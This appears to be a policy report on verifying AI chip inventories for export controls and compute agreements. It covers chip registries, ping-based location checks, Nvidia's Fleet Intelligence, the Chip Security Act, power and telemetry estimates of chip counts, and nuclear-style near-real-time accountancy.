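A registry holds one record per chip. At a minimum, the record would give the chip's unique identifier, type, owner, user, site, host server and status, with the date of the latest change. If the registry also kept old entries, a government could run a query to produce its inventory declaration for any past date.

Six kinds of event would change a record.

| Event | Who reports it | What changes | Record to compare it with |
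|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer | A new record opens | Factory output |
| Sale | Seller and buyer | Owner | Invoice, customs entry |
| Installation | Site operator | Site, server, user, status | Delivery note, location check |
| Move | Sending and receiving sites | Site | Shipping record |
| Failure | Site operator | Status | Warranty claim |
| Retirement | Owner | Status | Recycler's certificate |

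Two parties report each sale and each move, so neither can change the record alone. Failures and retirements are easier to fake. An operator who wanted to hide 1,000 working chips could report them as scrapped, so the registry would need to see the dead boards or a certificate from whoever destroyed them.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggested that the Commerce Department require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. These notices would supply inventory data on international sales, but not on installation, failure or retirement. The early part of a chip's life is also hard to record. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to send employees to watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination, which is expensive and open to abuse when there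 are millions of chips.

Someone also has to know where each chip is supposed to be. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user, and each company knows only its own part of the route. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore recommends making one body responsible for keeping track of every chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. This could be the government, the chip designers or trusted third parties.

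### When seller, buyer and site disagree

Suppose that at the end of March a seller reports shipping 10,000 chips, the buyer reports receiving 9,600, and the site reports 9,250 installed. The registry compares the three lists by serial number.

The 400 chips missing from the buyer's list are on a truck that arrives on April 3, so the next update will resolve this timing difference.

The buyer's list exceeds the site's by 350 chips. The buyer explains that 300 chips are spares in a storeroom and that 60 failed testing and went back to the seller. Those 360 chips more than cover the gap, so a verifier who had only totals would probably stop there. But a verifier with serial numbers can see that 50 of the installed chips were never part of this sale. They came from another of the buyer's sites, which still lists them, so they are counted twice. Only 9,200 of the 9,600 chips received are therefore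 installed. The spares and returns account for 360 of the remaining 400, which leaves 40 for the verifier to find.

Matching buyer and seller records can reveal missing chips only if each party keeps its records independently. If the buyer copied its list from the seller's invoice, the records would match even if a crate had been lost in transit. A registry should therefore require the buyer to scan the chips on arrival.

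Trade statistics are an example of two ledgers that disagree. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference fits a pattern of smuggling, but two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as differences in how they value goods or treat shipments in transit. Serial numbers would have let investigators ask about particular machines, but customs data give only values and broad product categories.

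### How many chips have been smuggled

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a wide 90% confidence range. The bottom of that range is close to the nearly 300,000 that indictments and investigative reporting have already revealed. Any higher figure, including the median, depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected.

In October 2026, Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET study, for *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The interview quotes another estimate, that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 alone. This estimate counts chips rather than H100-equivalents, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. Feldgoise says investigators have exposed over ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. The total depends heavily on whether half of the trade or 90% of it is still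 hidden.

In 2025 Nvidia argued that building large data centers from smuggled chips was neither technically nor economically feasible (Marketplace, 2025). Later evidence is hard to reconcile with that claim. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace the likely smuggling routes, which include purchases by universities, transshipment through Southeast Asia and a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny.

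### What a ping can prove

A registry records where a chip is supposed to be, and a ping-based location check tests whether it is there, or at least nearby, without sending an inspector.

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends back the result. The server checks the signature and how long the reply took. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old answer. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

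If the signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the chip can be no farther away than

d = v × t / 2.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. A 5 ms round trip allows 2.5 ms each way, so the chip is at most 500 km from the landmark.

The chip is probably much closer than 500 km, because cables rarely run straight and the chip and network equipment need time to respond. For example, the round trip to a chip 250 km away on a 375 km cable would take 3.75 ms, and 1.25 ms of processing would bring the total to 5 ms. The server can't tell this chip from one 500 km away on a straight cable with no processing delay. The 500 km limit assumes ordinary fiber. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per ms, so a cautious verifier would allow for 750 km.

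A circle with a 500 km radius covers about 785,000 square kilometers, an area larger than Texas. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, since the chip must lie where all the circles overlap, but they can't identify a specific building. Two data centers 10 km apart differ by at most 0.1 ms in round-trip time, and ordinary variations in routing and equipment can easily exceed that.

The imprecision of location checks matters less for export controls than it would for a compute declaration. A 5 ms reply to a landmark in Singapore proves that a chip is not in mainland China, which is what US regulators most want to know. But the chip could be in Singapore, much of peninsular Malaysia or part of Sumatra, and under a treaty a different government would be answerable for each. The ping also would not show that an operator had moved 10,000 chips between two declared sites near the same city.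 Verifying the sites listed in a declaration would still require inspections or evidence from the sites themselves.

An operator can't easily cheat a location check by delaying the chip's reply. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a delay enlarges the area where the chip might be, which draws suspicion. Putting a relay near the landmark doesn't help either, because the message still has to travel to the chip and back.

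Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A cheap device near the landmark could then use the key to respond in place of the chip while the chip ran somewhere else. They propose instead recognizing each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

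According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a network of fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and Nvidia could add location verification to its chips through a firmware update. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in 2024, pairs the pings with a central chip registry and estimates the set-up cost at less than $1 million. IAPS chose pings because they are hard to falsify, although they are much less precise than GPS.

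### What CSET found when it compared the methods

The CSET study examines whether location checks would be worth the money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces US export controls. It compares five categories of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

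Only physical inspections and pings met all four required criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Inventory management tools were among those that failed, which matters for compute declarations because these tools are the easiest source of a chip count. An operator can use its own asset software to fill in a return, but a verifier shouldn't treat the output as proof.

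The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling what each of the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Feldgoise tells Tavenner that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Pings also scale better as the number of chips grows. The study calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial", a less optimistic assessment than IAPS's figure of under $1 million. The two may not cover the same expenses, since a program has to pay for landmarks and also enroll chips, run a registry and investigate alerts.

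This consistent result is persuasive about relative cost, but it comes from a model, and the model is about finding smuggled chips. A treaty verifier would also want to confirm the count at each declared site, where an inspector can do things a ping can't, such as opening an undeclared cabinet.

CSET also acknowledges that location checks have significant shortcomings that limit their value and have received too little attention. The checks produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise says it is unknowable how much smuggling the added cost would deter. The study therefore recommends combining pings with physical inspections to follow up the leads. BIS would let companies choose their own method at first and could mandate one after a testing period. A certified third party would run the servers so that chip sellers would not be checking on their own customers.

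BIS would have trouble doing much of this work itself. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that, as of July 2026, the agency was struggling to carry out even its existing checks, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the remote-access rule

The nearest thing to a working location registry is Fleet Intelligence, a commercial tool Nvidia announced in December 2025 for monitoring the performance of customers' chips across data centers. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed that the tool could show which country chips were in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

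A year later, Nvidia was presenting Fleet Intelligence as an anti-smuggling measure. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia's statement describes the tool as a secure way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The statement does not list the data collected, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server telemetry and communications latency, the same kind of delay that a ping measures. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites in person after delivery.

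Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Providers in Southeast Asia may also have a commercial reason to accept it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that they must join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. This is a useful trial, but it covers only about 0.5% of the AI chips shipped by late 2025. The new requirement will increase coverage, but it leaves out US providers and does not address the very large cloud companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Fleet Intelligence also does not send data directly to the government. Customers use it to prepare for audits, so BIS may see the data long after a chip has moved.

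The same announcement commits Nvidia to applying a new US rule on remote access worldwide. A Chinese company may be able to rent chips in Malaysia instead of smuggling them, and BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions through data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a license since November 19, 2026 to supply advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

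"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is about 760 H100s. Operators have to combine the totals for linked data centers, so they can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between sites.

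The rule also requires licenses for sending these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. Exporters who use the exception must report the transactions, which would give BIS more data on who received the chips. Data centers that already serve the restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a license. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the terms could still change.

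Fleet Intelligence can't establish compliance with the remote-access rule by itself. The tool reports a chip's identity and location, while the rule depends on who is using the chip and who owns that user. A chip that stayed in the same rack in Singapore could start to require a license because the cloud company had signed a new customer. A registry used to check compliance would have to update the user column from the cloud company's customer records whenever a large contract changed.

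### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks for exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and it cleared committee for a vote of the full House on March 26, 2026, as BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports. By November it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

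The Chip Security Act's prospects improved on December 3. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signaled support for the first time for a set of bills restricting chip sales to China, though the report does not name them. The act was still not law at that point.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the House committee's text, which would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go to a foreign country or change hands inside one. The mechanism would have to allow, as far as practicable, reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. It could be hardware, firmware, software or periodic audits at the approved site, and the Commerce Department would decide which was enough.

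The bill's supporters argue that it demands little. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, says ping software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and reveal nothing about the models or data on it. Companies would report suspected diversion, and the government would not monitor the chips directly. The bill also allows for audits, which could cover data centers that can't answer a ping because they have no outside connection.

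In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them. Foster has a stake in the matter and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his claim. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that the checks are feasible, but it doesn't show whether they would work on millions of chips whose owners want to defeat them.

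A more basic objection, published in Tech Policy Press, is that location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to expect the bill to control who uses chips, but it is a weaker objection to location checks in a compute inventory, where location is one of the facts a state has to declare.

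John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told Marketplace that compulsory tracking could backfire if the goal is to preserve American supremacy in AI. Buyers who feared surveillance by a foreign vendor might choose other suppliers, and any chips they bought elsewhere would be missing from the American registry.

Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, thinks the bill is too weak. Periodic audits might be predictable, which would let an operator move chips before the auditors came, and a year is a long time to wait in AI. BISI describes another problem, in which smugglers pass inspections by showing non-functional replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. An auditor could guard against this by arriving unannounced and having a sample of chips sign a challenge on the spot.

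Even if the bill worked perfectly, it would leave a large gap in the data for compute declarations because it covers only chips in foreign countries. Chips that stay in the United States, which has received most of the world's AI compute, would need no security mechanism, so the US government would know more about the inventory in a country like Malaysia than about the inventory at home.

### Chips the registry would miss

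A registry that depends on American chip designers contains only their chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. None of these would appear in Nvidia's records. A registry that recorded chips at the factory would have included them but listed a front company as the customer, so its operators would have needed to check who owned the buyers. If a state makes chips in its own factories, the verifier has to rely on that state to report them, unless inspectors can monitor the factories.

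Designers could enroll new chips before they leave the factory, but millions are already in use, and many have changed hands. A firmware update can add location checks to an older chip only if the owner installs it, and the owner of a smuggled chip has a strong reason not to. A new registry would therefore need to start with an inventory of existing chips, including physical counts at the large sites. For years, its figures would be more reliable for recent chips than for old ones.

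Finally, a chip that is switched off can't respond to a ping. Many chips are off for innocent reasons, such as being in storage or awaiting connection, so a registry that treated every unresponsive chip as missing would give investigators too many false alarms. But if the registry ignored unresponsive chips, a smuggler could unplug chips before moving them. The status column helps because once an owner has declared that, say, 5,000 chips are in storage at a given warehouse, an inspector can count them.

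China would have to keep similar records for an agreement to work, but there appears to be no public evidence that it runs a chip-by-chip registry of its computing resources. It does have some of the data a registry would need. Kondi could trace purchases of restricted chips partly through Chinese government records, and Juniewicz's comparison relied on China's own import figures. These records cover transactions, but a registry would also need to record when chips are installed, moved and retired. Chinese officials might also hesitate to compile a complete list, since it would include smuggled chips and could expose the people who supplied them.

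## Power meters and chip telemetry as a source of inventory data

A chip registry is only as current as its last entry, but electricity use rises as soon as an operator switches a chip on, and data centers already meter it at several points. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists monitoring power consumption as one way to locate chips. AI chips also measure their own power draw, temperature and activity, and operators' software can collect the results. This data is cheap and updated frequently, but a verifier still has to work out the number of chips from it.

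### Signals from the grid to the chip

| Signal | Who controls it | Typical interval | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid meter | Electricity company | 15 minutes to an hour | Power the whole site takes from the grid |
| Building meter | Data center operator | Minutes or less | Power that reaches the computing equipment |
| Rack meter | Data center operator | About a minute | Which racks are running, and how hard |
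| Chip counters | Whoever runs the server's software | About a second | Each chip's power, utilization, memory use and temperature |
| Chip serial number | Whoever runs the server's software | On request | Which individual chips are switched on |

The grid meter is the only one of these that the operator doesn't control, but it misses any power the site generates itself. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, some data centers run their own power plants to open sooner. A verifier would need meters on those plants too.

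Inside the site, a building meter separates the power used for computing from the power used for cooling. Operators often place it at the uninterruptible power supply, the batteries that keep the equipment running through an outage. Rack meters give more detail. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from a server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The power strips in the server's rack sent readings over the network to the laboratory's management software, and the team sampled them once a minute.

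On Nvidia chips, software reads the counters through a library called NVML. Utilization usually means the share of time in which the chip is working on anything. Memory size helps identify the type of chip, since a standard H100 has 80 GB and an H200 has 141 GB. The software can list the chips that report serial numbers, so no estimate is needed for them.

### Estimating the number of chips

A verifier who has only the site's total power can estimate the number of chips as

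N = P / (PUE × p).

P is the facility's power, and PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of P to the power used by the computing equipment. The power per installed chip is p, which includes the chip's share of the power used by servers, networking and storage.

A site that draws 100 MW and has a PUE of 1.2 delivers about 83 MW to its computing equipment. At 1.4 kW per chip, that is enough for about 60,000 chips.

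The 1.4 kW figure is close to what an H100 server's specifications imply. A server with eight H100s is rated at a maximum of 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which makes 1.45 kW per chip. But Latif and colleagues measured a maximum draw of about 8.4 kW on such a server. Adding the same 14% gives 1.2 kW per chip, which raises the estimate to 69,000 chips. For a newer chip rated at 1,000 watts, Epoch AI's usual overhead factor of 1.74 gives about 1.7 kW, which lowers the estimate to 49,000.

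The same 100 MW could therefore correspond to between 49,000 and 69,000 chips, depending on the chip type and whether the verifier uses rated or measured power. The lower count could also represent more computing capacity, since newer chips are faster.

PUE adds further uncertainty. Epoch AI assumes a peak of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, and at 1.4 the central estimate drops from 60,000 chips to 51,000. A building meter removes this problem by measuring the computing equipment's power directly. It would also be a big improvement on outsiders' current estimates. Epoch AI often has to infer a site's computing power capacity from the size and number of its cooling units, and it expects 80% of those estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

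Design capacity is an even weaker guide to chip counts than metered power is. The Brookhaven racks receive 70 kW each and hold five servers, because the designers allowed for each server's rated maximum plus a safety margin. The server never drew its rated maximum, so Latif and colleagues suggest that the existing infrastructure could support a sixth server in each rack with the planned margin intact. An operator who filled every rack this way would have 20% more chips than the building's design implied.

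### Running chips and owned chips

The formula assumes that every chip is working hard. Latif and colleagues' measurements of the same eight-chip server at different loads show how much this assumption matters. The last column below gives 10 MW of server power divided by the draw per chip.

| What the server was doing | Typical draw | Chips that 10 MW could represent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (idle) | 1.86 kW | 43,000 |
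| Training an image classifier in small batches | 4.68 kW | 17,100 |
| Training the same classifier in large batches | 6.26 kW | 12,800 |
| Training a language model | 7.92 kW | 10,100 |
| Running a stress test | 8.43 kW | 9,500 |

A verifier who saw 10 MW and assumed full load would count about 9,500 chips, even if the building held 43,000 idle ones. The verifier could also overcount if ordinary servers were using part of the power.

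Average power readings are particularly misleading. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. If the 100 MW site averaged 60–80 MW, the formula would give 36,000 to 48,000 chips instead of 60,000. Peak power over several months is a better basis, since most chips will probably have run hard at the same time at least once.

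Even peak power draw doesn't reflect chips that were never switched on, and at any time many of the chips already sold are still awaiting installation. Meter readings can therefore support the number of chips a state declares as operating, but they can't confirm how many it owns.

Small groups of chips are also hard to find this way. The draft agreement would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s fill two servers, which draw about 17 kW at full load. That is roughly as much as two or three home chargers for electric cars, so an electricity company would have no reason to notice them.

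### How accurate the chips' own readings are

Early tests of chip power readings found faults that were very important for energy research. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and checked the readings from those they had physical access to against an external meter. The error was usually within 5% of the reading, or 35 watts on a 700-watt chip, whereas Nvidia's documentation specified 5 watts. The A100 and H100 also measured their power for only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. In one test, repeated runs of the same short program on an A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which parts of the run the sensor measured.

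These faults matter less for an inventory, because a verifier wants to know whether a chip is on and roughly how hard it has worked over hours or days. The H100's default reading is already an average over a full second. The errors also differ from card to card, so they should partly cancel out across thousands of chips.

Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, support this view. They attached a calibrated meter to a server with four H100s and trained 500 randomly chosen image models on one of the chips. Over single passes through the training data, the output of nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line tool, had a correlation of only 0.64 with the meter. Over whole training runs the correlation was 0.99. In 39% of the passes the tool had returned ten readings or fewer, when it should have returned about a hundred. In a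 follow-up with 20 models, reading NVML directly gave 0.99 even over single passes, so the weak point was the tool and not the sensor. (A high correlation doesn't rule out a constant bias, though. A sensor that always read 10% low would still correlate perfectly.)

A more recent comparison, *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026), found that the power reported by two Nvidia GPU models closely followed the power their machines drew at the wall, apart from a constant amount for the rest of the machine. Reported utilization was much less dependable in the paper's main experiment, which covered nearly 3,000 training runs on six GPU models. AMD's MI210 reported 100% utilization during all its runs, so its counter shows only whether the chip is busy.

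The same experiment shows why a verifier can't calculate the amount of training from energy use alone. When an A100 processed one text at a time, it averaged 0.4% of its theoretical speed but drew 189 watts. With 128 texts at a time, it ran about 70 times as fast, at 28% of its theoretical speed, but drew only 307 watts.

Nvidia's data-center chips keep a running total of the energy they have used, a feature most workstation and consumer cards lack, according to *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026). As with a household electricity meter, a monthly reading covers everything since the previous one. The study's software labels each figure with the method that produced it and records a failed measurement as "none" rather than zero. A compute verifier should require the same, because a chip whose broken sensor recorded zero would look switched off.

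Rack meters and chip counters are most useful together. Suppose a rack holds five H100 servers, all training a language model. The rack meter should show about 39.6 kW. If the chip feed lists only the 32 chips in four of the servers, the verifier would expect about 31.7 kW. The 7.9 kW difference is far larger than a 5% measurement error, so there is probably a fifth server whose chips aren't reporting. The comparison must allow for fans, storage and other parts that the chip counters don't cover, and it can't detect a server that is switched off.

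### Telling training from other work

Enforcing an agreement that restricts training would also require knowing what the chips are doing. Training takes about three times as much computation as inference (running a finished model) on the same amount of text. That difference affects power draw and other readings.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether ordinary chip counters are enough to recognize machine-learning training. They read nine counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It did not need access to the machine-learning models or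 their data, which should make it easier for companies to accept. When the researchers left one GPU model out of the learning examples and then tested the classifier on that model, accuracy on undisguised work was above 99% for every GPU model. Detection was less reliable when they disguised training in ways the classifier had not encountered.

These are good results, but a large site would still produce many false alarms. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training samples, which would be around 300 chips at any one time at a site with 10,000 chips running inference. A verifier should therefore respond only when many connected chips are flagged for hours.

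The experiments are also small compared with frontier training, which uses thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight chips, and *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, which looks for the repeating pattern of language-model training in power readings, used a single GPU. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if the operator can't alter the counters, so any treaty use would depend on tamper protection.

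### What the European Union and the United States already collect

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) already requires every EU data center with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report its energy use. At 1.4 kW per chip, that threshold is about 360 chips, so the rule covers sites much smaller than the 5,000-chip ones that concern Scher and Thiergart.

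Operators report by May 15 on the previous calendar year. As adopted in 2024, the form asks for:

- installed computing power and floor area
- total energy use, and the part used by computing equipment
- water use, reused heat and renewable energy
- server and storage capacity, and data traffic.

The regulation also specifies where to measure. Operators meter total energy where power enters the site, meter backup generators separately, and normally meter the energy of computing equipment at the uninterruptible power supply. They must keep records of their meters and measurement points for at least ten years.

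The form has no field for the number or type of AI chips. The most useful figure for a compute inventory would be installed computing power, the total nominal demand of the equipment in the computer rooms. Unlike a meter reading, it includes machines that are installed but idle.

Participation has been poor. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a consultants' report for the European Commission, counts 335 reporting data centers in Germany out of an estimated 529, or 63%. Across the EU, only a minority reported in the first round, and some member states sent nothing, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. These rates are approximate because nobody has a complete list of data centers and some of those counted may be too small to have to report.

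The reported figures also contain errors. The assessment gives the average site 17,075 kW of installed computing power, but its computing equipment used about 15.5 million kWh in the year, an average draw of about 1,760 kW, or 10% of what was installed. The medians give 48%, which is much more plausible. Most likely, a few operators entered figures in the wrong units. The assessment reports suspected unit errors in another indicator. A form that compared installed power with energy use before accepting the entries could have caught this.

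Problems continued in the second round, according to the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026), and concerns about confidentiality made them worse. The regulation keeps data on individual sites confidential, and only national and EU-wide figures are published. Averages for a type or size of data center appear only if the group contains at least three sites. But the Netherlands passed a law requiring publication and posted all its 2024 forms. According to a separate Uptime Institute report (2026), several of the largest cloud companies have refused to report and have told operators that host their servers to withhold data on some buildings. Since a few such companies own most of the world's AI chips, a compute declaration scheme would need them to take part, and so would need confidentiality rules that bind every government with access to the data.

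Operators' computers can send data straight to the European database, and the Commission has proposed that the database issue sustainability labels automatically, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*. But operators still supply the figures once a year, with about the same reporting lag as the IAEA's annual updates.

The United States has less data. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, launched pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one data center, so a company with twenty sites could answer fully while reporting on only one. The questions cover energy sources, electricity consumption and the characteristics of the site and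 its servers.

Companies could also decline to take part, because the type of clearance the EIA was using requires surveys to be voluntary. In April the agency said it planned to develop a mandatory survey after the pilots, which it expected to complete by September 30, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). The agency has reason to be careful, because in 2024 it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners and stopped after two companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, as Kearney reported for Reuters.

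Both the European and the American programs collect periodic statistics from operators. Neither gives the government a live feed from a meter.

### Which changes software could record

A compute agreement could connect some of these signals directly to the inventory. The table shows what each signal could do automatically and what an inspector would still have to check.

| Change | Signal | What software could do | What needs a person on site |
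|---|---|---|---|
| Large new load at a site | Grid or building meter | Request an updated declaration | See whether the load comes from AI chips |
| New server starts in a declared rack | Rack meter and serial numbers | List its chips as operating | Match a sample of serial numbers to real chips |
| Chip starts up at another declared site | Serial number | Change the chip's site | Check a sample at the new site |
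| Chip stops reporting | Chip counters | Mark it as not reporting | Find out whether it is stored, broken or gone |
| Inference cluster appears to be training | Chip counters | Send the operator a query | Examine the cluster and its records |
| Chips arrive in crates | None | Nothing | Count them |
| Owner scraps a chip | None, apart from its silence | Mark it as not reporting | Inspect the remains |

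Grid meters would detect only large changes. Adding 1,000 chips to the 100 MW site would raise its peak demand by about 1.7 MW, and adding 5,000 would raise it by 8.4 MW. If the site usually runs at 60–80% of capacity, either increase could be mistaken for a temporary rise in workload. An automatic request for an update would therefore work best if triggered by a sustained rise above the site's previous peak. A rack meter is far more sensitive, since even an idle eight-chip server adds nearly 2 kW.

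The number of inspections would depend on how many automatic updates had an innocent explanation. Chips stop reporting whenever an operator restarts a server or repairs a network link, so sending an inspector each time would be wasteful. The software could wait a few days, request an explanation from the operator, and refer only unexplained cases to inspectors. Inspectors could use the time saved to check storerooms and loading docks, where meters would not help.

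Meters also can't show who owns or rents a running chip, so those columns of the declaration would still have to come from sales and customer records.

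## How nuclear plants test near-real-time accounts for losses

A power meter gives a chip verifier an estimate, which is less useful than a count, but nuclear inspectors have worked with estimates for decades. A reprocessing plant cuts up spent reactor fuel, dissolves it in nitric acid and separates out the plutonium, which moves through the plant first as a solution and later as a powder. Operators can't count it in these forms, so they weigh, sample and analyze it. Every measurement has some error, so even an honest plant's books never balance exactly. Inspectors have to judge whether a shortfall is too large for measurement error to explain.

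### Why a yearly balance is too slow and too coarse

For a conventional yearly balance, the operator stops the plant, flushes the material into tanks where staff can measure it, and calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory.

A positive MUF (material unaccounted for) means that the plant holds less material than its records list. Someone may have taken the material, or it may have leaked or stuck to the inside of a pipe. The difference may also be a measurement error.

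Nakahara, Kikuchi and colleagues point out in *Features of statistical tests adopted in the Near Real Time Accountancy system* that the uncertainty in a plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) grows with the amount of material it handles. Spent fuel is about 1% plutonium, so a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes a year handles about 8,000 kg of plutonium. If the plant measures that flow with an uncertainty of 1%, its yearly MUF is uncertain by 80 kg. That is ten times the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity, which is roughly what a state would need for one bomb.

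Suppose the 80 kg is one standard deviation and inspectors will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. They then have to set the alarm at a MUF of about 132 kg. If someone removed 8 kg during the year, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%. It would reach 95% only if they took more than 260 kg.

A yearly balance is also slow. Material that disappears in January may go unnoticed until the following winter. But the IAEA aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could turn the plutonium into weapon parts in weeks.

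### Closing the books while the plant runs

Under near-real-time accountancy (NRTA), the operator balances its plutonium accounts every few days or weeks without emptying the plant. At an agreed cut-off time, instruments record the level and density of the liquid in each tank, and staff take samples to measure its plutonium concentration. Volume times concentration gives the amount of plutonium in the tank.

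Some of the plutonium is in pipes, pumps, evaporators and separation columns, where nobody can measure it directly. Engineers estimate this part from flow rates and the design of the equipment. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that the operator of the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan built scale models of its separation columns and plutonium evaporator to develop the formulas for these estimates. Operators also try to choose a cut-off time when most of the plutonium is in tanks where it can be measured, which keeps the estimated part small.

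More frequent balances help most with sudden losses. In one month the example plant handles about 667 kg, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg. If 8 kg disappeared within a single month, an alarm set for a 5% false-alarm rate would sound about one time in three, compared with one time in sixteen for the yearly balance. The monthly estimate is optimistic because it leaves out errors in measuring the stock inside the plant. If a thief took the 8 kg evenly over a year, each monthly balance would be short by only 0.7 kg, far too little to notice by itself, so analysts look at the whole series of balances.

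Nuclear plants can't treat successive material balances as independent, because each period's closing inventory is the next period's opening inventory. If staff measure the stock 2 kg too high at the end of March, the material unaccounted for (MUF) comes out 2 kg too low for March and 2 kg too high for April. The April figure on its own looks like a loss, even though no material is missing.

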